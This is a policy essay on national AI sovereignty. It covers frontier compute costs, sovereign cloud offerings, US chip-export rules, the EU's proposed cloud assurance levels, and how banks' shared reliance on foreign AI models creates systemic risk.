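Criminals can download the same weights. The delay before open models match closed ones gives defenders time to fix the flaws that the best closed models find. For hacking, AISI estimated this delay at 6 to 10 months during most of 2025, but at only 4 to 7 months by July 2026. So as open models become a better fallback for hospitals, the people who protect those hospitals have less time to fix flaws. This is a serious argument for developers to hold back some abilities before they publish a model, as Moonshot did, but a much weaker one for banning models that are already public,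 because only law-abiding users would give up their copies.

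## Whether building at home reduces dependence

Many governments want more than a stored copy of someone else's model, so they are paying for national data centres and national models, often so that no foreign government can cut them off. Critics reply that most of these projects rely on American suppliers, so a country that builds at home only swaps one kind of foreign control for another. They are largely right that foreign control remains, but the kind of control matters a great deal, because installed chips keep working after an embargo, while a provider can shut off a hosted model the same day.

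### The rising cost of the frontier

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, by 3.5-fold a year, mainly because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance each year. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects a Meta site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

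A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years to build. Electricity supply also limits most countries. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI calculates that 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. These countries could host a few gigawatt-scale sites but would struggle to match the American total.

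A single training run is much cheaper than the site it runs on. The most expensive so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data. But that figure covers only hardware and energy for one run. Research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the full cost of developing models like GPT-4, according to a 2024 breakdown by Epoch AI. A developer must also pay for experiments and for serving its customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

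### The falling cost of catching up

It keeps getting cheaper to match what frontier models could do a year or two ago. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 13-fold a year on average. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, and the decline had slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates vary widely with the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold.

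Those are costs of using a model. The cost of training one to a past standard also seems to be falling quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that the compute needed falls about 60-fold a year, though the estimate depends on subjective weights.

A rough calculation shows what this means for a state with a fixed budget. Suppose a frontier run costs *F* today, frontier costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and the cost of repeating an old result falls 10-fold a year. Matching the frontier of *L* years ago then costs *F* / 35^*L*, so a state that can spend *B* on a run will be behind by

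*L* = ln(*F*/*B*) / ln(35) years.

If a frontier training run costs $500 million (*F*) and the state spends $50 million (*B*), the state is about eight months behind the frontier. A year later, a frontier run costs $1.75 billion, and the state, still spending $50 million, is a full year behind. It falls about four months further behind every year, even though its own models keep improving.

Actual national models do worse than this. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that every government-backed model trained from scratch was far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds had fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The price of computer time is probably not the main obstacle. South Korea's A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, was trained in about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, Hyperstack's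 price for the older H100, that would be roughly $5 million. The formula leaves out the experienced researchers, good data and failed experiments that a developer also needs to catch up.

### What a billion dollars buys

The table shows what $1 billion would buy if a state spent all of it on one thing. India's national AI programme has a similar budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.2 billion, according to *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025).

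| Purchase | What $1 billion buys |
| --- | --- |
| A data centre, at the cost per megawatt of a large American site | About 26 megawatts, a fortieth of a gigawatt site |
| Compute, at Anthropic's recent rate of spending | About nine days |
| Final training runs at the frontier | One or two, without staff, experiments or a successor |
| Rented chips to run Kimi K3, at Hyperstack's price | About 350 working copies for five years |
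| Open-weight models adapted to local languages | 100 or more, at Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of under $10 million each |

The data centre would probably be smaller than the table indicates, since the estimate assumes a very large American operator. It also wouldn't last without continued funding. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of owning and running such a site at $8.5 million per megawatt a year, so the state would need about $220 million a year to keep 26 megawatts running.

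A billion dollars therefore can't buy a country a lasting place at the frontier, but it can buy enough capacity to run other people's published models for a health service or a tax office, with money left over for a few models of its own. That wouldn't be enough to replace Mythos for cyber defence, though it might be enough to keep hospitals working.

### Who supplies "sovereign" projects

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the best evidence on what governments have bought. It includes a project only if a government materially supports it, it aims to build up domestic AI as a national asset, and it produces infrastructure, a model or a dataset. Where the budget is public, the government must have put in at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The index excludes the United States, China and governments that only buy ready-made commercial AI.

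By June 2026, CNAS's index contained 184 projects in 67 countries. The ten largest spenders accounted for roughly 90 percent of all disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan for nearly two-thirds. About 70 percent of infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner in April, and 63 percent do now. Four-fifths of the projects with a disclosed foreign partner involve an American company, so about half of all infrastructure and model projects in the index have a known American partner.

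The fall from 70 to 63 percent is weak evidence of growing independence, because the figures depend on what projects disclose. CNAS is supposed to count a chip supplier as a partner, but its entry for A.X K1 lists only Korean partners, although the model's developers trained it on Nvidia chips. Other entries don't specify the chips. The true share of projects that need foreign technology must be higher than 63 percent, and for compute it may be close to 100. CNAS finds it hard to envision any such project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

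The index also treats very different relationships alike. A university that bought American chips two years ago and a ministry whose entire cloud is run by an American company both count as having a foreign partner, but only the ministry could lose its service overnight.

CNAS concludes that building national data centres to escape American clouds shifts exposure from one layer of American technology to another, and that most countries can only manage their dependence. The index supports the point that some exposure remains, but it doesn't compare the harm a cut-off would do before and after a project, so it can't show whether the shift was worth the money.

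### What stays foreign in Europe, the UAE and India

The European Union plans "gigafactories", very large public-private data centres meant mainly for training frontier models. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) report in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* that the plan is struggling with funding gaps, uncertain demand and disputes over governance. The American company Oracle operates Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud", which has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country, and spreads its money over chips for researchers, language data and models. The last column of the table is an inference from who runs the machines.

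| Programme | What is under domestic control | What stays foreign | What a foreign order could stop at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | The sites, and who gets time on them | Chips, and probably the clouds that later serve the models | Models served from American clouds |
| Abu Dhabi's cloud | The location of the data, and the government department that sponsors it | Chips and the cloud operator | Potentially the whole service |
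| India's national programme | Language data, some models, access to subsidised chips | Chip designs, including Google's, and some cloud services | Whatever an American cloud company runs |

Abu Dhabi's project has about three times the budget of India's programme but leaves much more day-to-day control with a foreign company. This arrangement fits the UAE's wider choice to align with the United States. India's approach leaves it short of chips but gives it datasets and models that nobody abroad can withdraw.

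None of the three has a good alternative to American chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with Chinese chips, that has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. A buyer who turned to Huawei would also be replacing dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

### Sovereignty as a product

American companies now sell products meant to make countries less dependent on American companies. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveyed these products for a Stanford institute that receives money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia had helped set up what it calls AI factories, complete data centres designed around its chips, in 25 countries. Sales described as sovereign reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue.

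Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell sovereign clouds, which protect customers to very different degrees. In the most basic version, the American company still owns and runs everything but keeps the data in the customer's country, sometimes encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Such keys can prevent the provider from reading the data, but not from suspending the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues interpret as an admission that they could receive such an order.

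A stronger version puts a local company in charge. In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. American authorities would find it much harder to give S3NS orders, but Google could presumably stop sending it software updates. The strongest version, used by armies and intelligence agencies, is a cloud with no connection to the American company's network. It should keep working for some time after a cut-off, though outside analysts doubt that all these systems are as isolated as their sellers claim.

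OpenAI offers countries local access to models that it still owns. It had 18 national partnerships by June 2026, about half of them linked to its Stargate data-centre programme. Britain was to have one of the data centres, but lost that capacity when OpenAI shelved the project on its own initiative rather than on a government's order.

The researchers found that these products meet real needs, such as keeping government records in the country, and give some local developers their first access to AI chips. They also found that the products often change the form of a country's dependence and can deepen it, for example because moving software away from Nvidia's chips means rewriting a lot of code. A government worried about a repeat of what happened in June should care most about who could keep the system running immediately afterward.

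### DeepL and the pull of American clouds

Kaltheuner and Saari go further than CNAS, arguing that European spending can make dependence worse. If a government encourages businesses to use more AI, most will choose the best closed models, which run on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. If it pays for a training centre, the resulting model still needs machines that can answer millions of requests quickly, and those will often be in an American cloud. If it pays for European machines to do this, American AI companies may be the only customers big enough to fill them.

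European clouds can't easily break this cycle. Customers don't come because the clouds lack competitive models. Developers of closed models don't offer them through European clouds, and the largest open-weight models need expensive chips that would sit idle until customers came. In June 2026, the largest model at the German provider IONOS was Llama 3.1, which had last led its field in mid-2024. Amazon can more easily risk buying the chips because it can use spare ones itself.

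Kaltheuner and Saari's main example is DeepL, a translation company that trains its own models in Sweden and had made a selling point of processing customers' data on its own servers in Germany and Iceland. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would start using Amazon's cloud as well. They think DeepL had little choice. Its multinational customers wanted the same fast service everywhere, live voice translation leaves little time for data to travel from Sweden, and borrowing to build data centres would have looked bad before a planned stock-market listing. Amazon's online marketplace also gave it a way to reach business customers.

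DeepL's move is good evidence that a successful European model doesn't by itself lead to a European cloud. It is much weaker evidence about subsidies, because DeepL's reasons were commercial and would have applied without any public programme. DeepL also still owns its models, so if Amazon cut it off, it could move them to other machines and offer a slower service with less reach. The Swedish company Lovable, which lets people build software by chatting with an AI, is in a weaker position because losing access to its suppliers' models would take away the core of its service. Kaltheuner and Saari's *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (2026) describes how Lovable sends its users' requests to models from Anthropic and Google, and how Anthropic then appeared to be developing a competing product.

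Defenders of national spending can reply that moving foreign control from the model to the chip makes a country much less dependent, because a ministry with its own machines and a stored model can keep working through an embargo until the machines wear out. An embargo still does harm, as American export controls did when they badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. But a delay gives a government time to negotiate or find other suppliers.

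A domestic model doesn't have to be at the frontier to be useful. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Even a European data centre rented to American companies has some value in an emergency, since its European operator could run open-weight models on the chips if the tenants left.

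This reply works only if governments pay for the right things. A centre for training AI models does little for a hospital that needs its scans sorted tomorrow, so Kaltheuner and Saari's criticism of Europe's emphasis on training is convincing. Public bodies could instead guarantee the early demand that European cloud providers lack by buying their services.

Governments could also buy their chips later. *Chasing the AI cloud in Europe* suggests building the data centres first and waiting for a glut of cheap chips, which it says could cut the cost tenfold. At the recent rate of improvement, a tenfold gain in performance per dollar would take almost six years, so the plan depends on a glut lowering prices sooner. The paper also recommends using several chip designers, which would make Europe less dependent on Nvidia. But two of the alternatives it mentions, Groq and Cerebras, are also American,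 so buying from them would not protect Europe from decisions by the US government.

### A model of control and openness

Singh and Sengupta, of the consultancy Accenture, express the trade-off mathematically. In their model, a government divides a budget among four things: data (*D*), compute (*C*), control over models (*M*) and fit with local languages and values (*N*). Spending on each one raises it, with diminishing returns. Control over models gets an extra boost, *θDC*, when data and compute are both strong. The sovereignty score, *S*, is a weighted average of the four.

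The government also chooses its openness, *O*, from 0 (complete isolation) to 1 (full participation in international networks). Openness brings benefits that gradually level off, but each unit of it adds the same amount of exposure to foreign suppliers. The government maximises

*W* = *αS* + (1 − *α*) *g* ln(1 + *kO*) − *λpO*

where *α* is the weight it puts on sovereignty, *g* and *k* describe the benefits of openness, *p* is the exposure each unit brings, and *λ* is how much the government minds it. Setting the extra benefit of openness equal to the extra cost gives the best level:

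*O* = (1 − *α*)*g* / *λp* − 1/*k*

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at that limit. The other result is that a government should spend on all four until the next rupee adds as much to the score in one as in another. In practice it should buy data and compute together, because chips without useful data sit idle.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that neither isolation nor full openness is usually best. Their model shows that partial openness can be best, but not that it is best for most countries, because that depends on costs and benefits of openness that they don't estimate. With *α* = 0.5, *g* = 1 and *k* = 4, the best openness is 0.75 if *λp* is 0.5, and 0.25 if *λp* is 1. But full openness is best whenever *λp* is 0.4 or less, and isolation is best whenever it is 2 or more.

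The model's more important assumption for the dispute about building at home is that spending never affects exposure. The budget appears only in *S*, so a country that builds nothing and one that builds a huge data centre have the same best level of openness and the same exposure. A billion dollars of compute also raises the score by the same amount whether a ministry or Oracle runs it. The model therefore assumes that home spending increases sovereignty, which both CNAS and Kaltheuner and Saari dispute.

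A small change would let the model represent their objection. Suppose a fraction *φ* of the new compute stays under foreign control, and exposure becomes *p*(*O* + *φC*). More compute then helps only if

*α*(*w*₁ + *w*₂*θD*) > *λpφ*

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights on compute and on control over models. With *α* and *λp* both at 0.5, equal weights of 0.25, *θ* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.4, building is worthwhile only if *φ* is below 0.3, and that's before counting what it costs. Critics in effect think *φ* is close to 1, because the chips are nearly all American. Defenders would count only what a foreign order could actually stop, which makes *φ* much smaller for a ministry's own machines than for Abu Dhabi's cloud.

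### What would settle the question

Nobody has published good estimates of that fraction, but governments could measure it. An operator could cut a national data centre off from its foreign accounts, licences and software updates for a week, and record which services still worked. It could also estimate how long those services would last without new parts. CNAS, whose index only lists partners, could add these results and who runs each system.

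It would be best to start with projects that are already running, since Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found a large gap between countries' ambitions and their operational capacity. Singh and Sengupta suggest publishing the share of time that national chips are in use, with a target above 75 percent, and the cost of leaving each foreign supplier. Idle chips are a waste in normal times, but some spare capacity is useful in an emergency.

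Testing Kaltheuner and Saari's claim would require several years of data on where AI requests go, as well as data on where publicly funded models run a year after training and how much publicly funded compute American companies rent. Researchers could compare countries that subsidised AI heavily with similar ones that didn't. If American clouds' share of requests rose faster in the first group, and essential services there were no quicker to replace a lost supplier, the subsidies would have increased dependence. If replacement times fell from months to days, the spending would have reduced dependence, even if every machine still used Nvidia chips.

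## Limits set for states and public buyers

A government can also limit dependence by law, without building anything. It can set a numerical cap, decide which suppliers public bodies may use, or announce a target with no penalty for missing it. The United States' AI diffusion rule of January 2025 set detailed caps, but they applied to sellers and served American security. The European Union (EU) is considering a law on which cloud services its public bodies may buy. Neither measure caps how much a country may rely on foreign AI models.

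### American caps on where chips could go

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, divided the world into three groups in its diffusion rule. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the first group, the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, which could import advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect BIS to refuse a licence. Every other country could import chips up to a quota. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were on the list of allies, so the quota would have applied to Portugal but not to Spain.

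The law firm Perkins Coie put the quota at roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country. Qatar's later deal lets its national AI company alone get up to twice that many. A government could get a larger quota by giving Washington assurances, but BIS's list of countries that had done so was empty when the rule came out.

Large cloud companies could apply for a general approval to build data centres in many countries. In return, BIS limited how much of its total AI computing power an approved American company could place abroad:

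- no more than 50 percent outside the United States
- no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group

An approved company from an allied country had to meet only the 25 and 7 percent limits.

The rule counted processing power, so a more powerful chip would have used up more of a company's allowance. An American company with a million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put the other 500,000 in Ireland, because no separate limit applied to a single ally. Outside the allied group, it could have put at most 250,000 chips in total and 70,000 in any one country, such as India, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the whole 250,000. Once it reached the limit in India, it would have had to install about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it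 added there.

These caps would have done little to help a country worried about its dependence. They applied to each company separately, so five American companies of that size could have put a total of 350,000 chips in India, and India could still have relied on them for all its imported compute.

Approved companies also needed permission to train the largest closed models, those using more than 10^26 operations, outside the allied group. They could store the weights of such models outside the group only in data centres that companies from the group owned or ran. The rule did not restrict access to hosted models, so a hospital in Portugal could have kept using one. But an approved company could not have given the Portuguese government a copy of the weights to keep as a fallback in a government data centre.

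One condition did limit buyers' dependence on foreign chips, but only on Chinese ones. Approved companies had to show that they no longer relied on advanced chips from Chinese companies, which amounts to an exposure limit of zero. An Indian or Emirati company that wanted approval would have had to give up the main alternative to American chips.

### Twenty-two months on the books

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement, even though Commerce had told its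 staff not to enforce it. A control on exports of model weights was therefore still law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, although he relied on a different provision.

US officials struggled to agree on a replacement, and in March 2026 they withdrew a draft. They had considered asking foreign governments for assurances before companies in those countries could import up to 100,000 chips. For 200,000 or more, they had considered requiring either security guarantees or investment in American data centres, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

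BIS removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The same regulation introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone there might divert them. The day before BIS filed the regulation, Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which refers to mutually beneficial access to technology.

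Chips for American companies in those five countries need no licence if the exporter reports them. A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in São Paulo can import without one. This makes it more likely that Brazil's new compute will be in data centres that an American order could shut down immediately.

Exporters also now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The owner of a Malaysian data centre may therefore not be free to choose its customers, even if it owns all the machines.

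### Four levels for European public buyers

The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic. The act would limit dependence by setting rules for which cloud services public bodies may use. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there since. The Commission worries about foreign access to data and sudden interruptions of service.

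The proposal would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels". The table combines the Commission's text with the short descriptions in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

| Level | Main requirement | Who checks it | Which public purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider itself | All cloud services, as a minimum |
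| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | An independent auditor | Activities that matter to public order |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | An independent auditor | Particular cases where level 2 is not enough |
| 4 | A transparent supply chain under EU control, free of foreign interference | An independent auditor | The most critical cases, including defence |

Each member state would assess its own public services and decide which need level 2, 3 or 4. The assessment would cover sectors such as health and energy as well as defence, policing, border control and the courts. The Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels. It would publish guidance, but two countries could still reach different conclusions about the same kind of hospital.

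Foreign-controlled companies could qualify for level 3 only if the Commission found that their home country has safeguards that leave no risk of unauthorised access to data or disruption of the service. The United States seems unlikely to meet that test after the June suspension. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which the Commission consulted while preparing the proposal, seem more likely to meet it.

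These rules determine which services are eligible, but they don't cap the foreign share. A government could buy all its level 1 services from American companies with data centres in Europe and still comply. For a level 3 function, any service that fails the test is excluded. This fits the earlier argument for limiting particular functions first.

Some countries already have rules of this kind. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* (2026) describes France's SecNumCloud standard and Germany's C3A criteria, under which foreign providers must meet a national definition of sovereignty or risk exclusion from government work. Under the French standard, no single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of a provider, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39 percent. These caps apply only to ownership, so a ministry could still run all its systems on one provider that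 meets them.

The EU proposal was still awaiting adoption when Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) appeared on 3 August. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the proposal before it can become law, and they may change the levels.

### The model behind the service

The Commission treats remote access to a hosted AI system as a cloud service, so whoever delivers that access to a public body would need the right assurance level. But the definition expressly excludes the AI system itself and its underlying model.

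Presumably, a European company could therefore qualify for level 3 while running an American model on its own machines. That would protect a hospital's records better than sending them to an American cloud. It would give less protection against an order like the one in June, which applied regardless of who owned the machines. A hospital using Fable through a French cloud company would probably have lost access that evening too.

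A Chinese open-weight model on the same French machines would have kept working, and its training location wouldn't disqualify it under the proposal's definition. So the levels would help most when a public body combines a European cloud with a model that nobody can withdraw, but nothing in the definition encourages that combination.

For AI systems themselves, the Commission proposes a preference, under which public buyers would award points for "European added value", such as using European technology, doing the necessary research in the EU, or using hardware designed or made there. The suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, and the Commission doesn't want the criterion to decide who wins. It could still do so in a close contest, because a European bid with all 15 points would beat a foreign bid with none if it trailed by fewer than 15 points on everything else. Few contests would have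 the full 15-point gap, because an American company with a laboratory in Paris could earn some of the points and a European one using Nvidia chips would miss others.

The proposal also sets a target, with no penalty for missing it. Member states should "aspire" to give small and medium-sized companies at least 25 percent of their contracts for innovative cloud and AI services, and would report their progress to the Commission. This might help European start-ups, but the target is based on the size of suppliers, regardless of where they come from.

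### Objections from both sides of the Atlantic

Silva reports that American cloud companies were lobbying against exclusion before the Commission published its text, arguing that it would be discriminatory. In *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, Szczepanski (2026) reported criticism from American technology companies on the day of publication. The law firm Jones Day warns in *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) that the proposal's "open source first" principle for public purchases is a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software.

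Level 3 plainly discriminates by ownership, so the dispute is over whether the EU has a good enough reason. The European Commission relies on an exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement that allows restrictions necessary to protect public order. This probably explains why the proposal ties levels 2 to 4 to a risk assessment about public order instead of applying them to every purchase. The June suspension strengthened the Commission's case by giving it an actual interruption to cite. But the exception covers only necessary measures, so a government would have trouble defending level 3 for its parks department.

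Silva reports that an EU official described "very effective lobbying" that portrayed the sovereignty plans as too expensive and burdensome. The Commission accepts that public authorities and cloud providers would face compliance costs, but expects savings on IT systems and faster purchasing to offset the authorities' costs. That seems optimistic where a European service costs more or works less well than the American one it replaces, as in the earlier calculation for the hospital that sorts urgent scans.

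European cloud companies make the opposite complaint, that level 1 would let American companies qualify with buildings in Europe. The Commission partly agrees, writing that the sovereign clouds now on sale don't deal with the reach of foreign laws or the possibility of disruption. Yet level 1 would be enough for any public service unless a risk assessment moves it to a higher level, so much depends on how strict each government is. Advocates of open-source software told the Commission that ownership rules are not enough, because a public body can be just as stuck with a European supplier if it can't move its systems elsewhere.

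### The 65 percent benchmark for raw materials

The EU has already set a numerical limit on how much it buys from one country, though for minerals rather than AI. Under its Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, the EU aims to ensure that by 2030 no single outside country supplies more than 65 percent of its annual consumption of any strategic raw material, at any relevant stage of processing. When the Commission proposed the law, China supplied about 97 percent of the EU's magnesium.

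The benchmark is a target, and no company or government pays a fine if the EU misses it. To reach it, the law mainly speeds up permits for mines and processing plants and has large manufacturers examine the risks in their supply chains. The limit applies to the EU as a whole, so an individual factory can still buy all its magnesium from China.

Two features would carry over well to AI. A limit per country would address the danger of an order from a single government, which a limit per company would not. A limit at each stage of processing would avoid having to decide which country a finished AI service comes from. A hospital's AI service might run a Chinese model in a British-owned data centre in Norway, on chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese factory made.

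Current market shares give a rough idea of what a 65 percent limit at each stage would mean. Taiwan's factories make 92 percent of advanced chips, so the EU could hardly meet the limit there by 2030. Three American companies have over 70 percent of the European cloud market. If European companies took all the share those three would have to give up, their own share would grow by at least a third, from 15 percent to 20 or more. For models, no country would exceed the limit by number of releases, because China and the United States each produced less than half of the frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025. But the number of releases is almost no guide to which models Europeans use.

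### What a cap on foreign AI would count

Tonnes measure a country's need for magnesium fairly well, but AI has no equivalent unit. Whether a country complies with a limit on its reliance on foreign AI can depend on which unit the limit uses.

A hypothetical health service spends $10 million a year on AI, with $7 million going to American hosted models and $3 million to the local staff and electricity needed to run an open-weight model on Nvidia chips it already owns. The open-weight model answers 60 percent of requests. Of the service's 20 critical functions that use AI, 4 depend on American hosted models that it could not replace within 30 days.

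| Unit | American share | Against a 65 percent cap | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | 70% | Over | The share falls when the supplier cuts its price |
| Chips the service owns | 100% | Over | Installed chips keep working after an embargo |
| Requests | 40% | Under | A discharge letter counts as much as an urgent scan |
| Critical functions it could not restore in 30 days | 20% | Under | Someone has to decide what is critical and test it |

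Spending is the easiest measure to audit, because public bodies keep invoices. But if the American supplier halved its prices, its share would drop to 54 percent and the service would comply without changing anything. AI prices fall quickly enough to make this a serious problem. A spending cap would also tempt the service to buy an expensive domestic product it hardly uses.

A cap measured in chips works better for sellers than for buyers. BIS could count processing power because each cloud company knew which chips it owned and had to report them twice a year. A buyer of hosted models doesn't own the chips that run them, so counting the buyer's own chips would miss that use. It would also penalise the health service for owning the chips that would keep it running after a cut-off.

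Counting requests comes closer to measuring actual use, and a health service could do it from its own records. But the service could also meet a cap by sending thousands of trivial questions to its own model. Weighting requests by length or computing time would prevent the crudest form of this, but a long meeting summary would still count for more than a short answer about a suspected stroke.

Critical functions are the best unit, since counting them comes closest to measuring the harm a cut-off would do. But a percentage is the wrong kind of limit for them. A 65 percent cap would allow 13 of the 20 functions to fail together, and the other 7 would do little for patients who depend on those 13. A maximum replacement time for each function would make more sense, and EU governments could add it to the risk assessments in the Commission's proposal. EU financial law already makes banks plan function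 by function for the loss of a technology supplier.

For the hospital that uses a model to sort urgent scans, a 30-day ceiling would cut the loss caused by a permanent withdrawal from $3.6 million to $1.2 million. The hospital would have to do most of the work of approving a substitute before any withdrawal, and show in a test that it could finish within 30 days. The ceiling would change nothing for the hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters, and a government could leave that hospital's choice of model alone, however much of its budget went to an American company.

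## Limits set for firms, with banks as the main case

A company can set its own ceiling on replacement time without a law. Most companies can decide whether to do so using the same calculation as the hospital. A software company whose product would stop without one foreign model should probably limit that reliance, but a company that only uses the model to draft emails doesn't need to.

Banks are a harder case because they do similar tasks, often with the same suppliers, and many other people suffer if several banks stop operating at the same time.

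### Why a bank's own choice can be too risky

Suppose a bank screens payments for fraud with a hosted American model. Without the model, it would have to delay payments, at a cost of €1 million a day. The bank estimates a 5 percent chance each year of an 18-day suspension, and a fallback that would prevent the whole loss costs €1 million a year. The fallback's expected saving is 0.05 × 18 × €1 million, or €900,000 a year, so the bank sensibly decides against it.

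Suppose ten banks use the same model. If only one had trouble, its customers could pay with another bank's card, but if all ten have trouble together, shops go unpaid and wages arrive late, at a further cost of, say, €4 million a day for each bank. Each fallback would then save €4.5 million a year in expected harm, but most of that saving would go to people other than the bank paying for the fallback. Competition doesn't help much either, because a bank has little reason to fear losing customers to rivals that fail at the same time.

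Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) at the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, warned of a related problem in *The rise of artificial intelligence*. If AI suppliers are concentrated and the financial system uses their tools widely, some suppliers may become too big to fail, and the public would bear part of the cost of keeping them going.

A bank's own experience is also a poor guide to the risk. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). Failures at outside suppliers caused about 29 percent of them. At that rate, the average firm would have a major incident caused by a supplier roughly once in 19 years, while regulators hear of nearly a thousand a year. The figures cover technology suppliers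 of every kind, and two-thirds of all the incidents did little or no harm.

### What the ECB and the ESRB found

*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a study that the ECB published on 18 November, examined how AI could spread trouble between financial firms. The study draws on recent surveys, information from banks and investment funds, and new research, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Eurostat figures, for example, show that about 20 percent of EU companies used some form of AI in 2025, up roughly 6.5 percentage points in a year. Anthropic's data show that the share of task-oriented conversations on its Claude website in which people handed over whole tasks rose from 27 percent in January to 39 percent in August 2025.

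The study's main finding about suppliers is that banks can share a risk even when they use AI for different things. One bank may use a model to score loans and another may use it to look for fraud, but both would be in trouble if the model's developer or cloud company failed. A bank can also be exposed through borrowers whose businesses depend on AI. The study also includes its own indicator of companies' exposure to AI's opportunities and risks, and the exposed companies were mainly in information technology and finance.

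This is reasonable evidence that the shared risk exists, but adoption figures are a poor guide to its size. The surveys also used different definitions and questions, so their results are not directly comparable. To estimate the harm from a cut-off, supervisors would need to know which critical functions each bank runs on which model, and how long each would take to replace. The study calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

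The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that watches for risks to the whole financial system, was more concerned about foreign control. It adopted its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June, during the suspension of Anthropic's models, and published it on 7 July. It had just raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe". The warning says that the concentration of leading AI developers outside the EU exposes Europe to "strategic dependency and geopolitical risk", and that those few developers themselves depend on cloud companies.

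The ESRB didn't propose a cap, though. It wanted Europe to get adequate access to new frontier models, because attackers will eventually have similar ones and banks need to find their own weaknesses first. It also opposed limiting access to certain countries or kinds of institutions, because this would fragment the EU's single market in finance and make it less liquid. It called on the EU to build up its own capacity and "strategic autonomy" in the accompanying press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The warning is therefore a reason to worry about dependence, but a strict limit on American models would worsen the lack of access that also concerned the ESRB.

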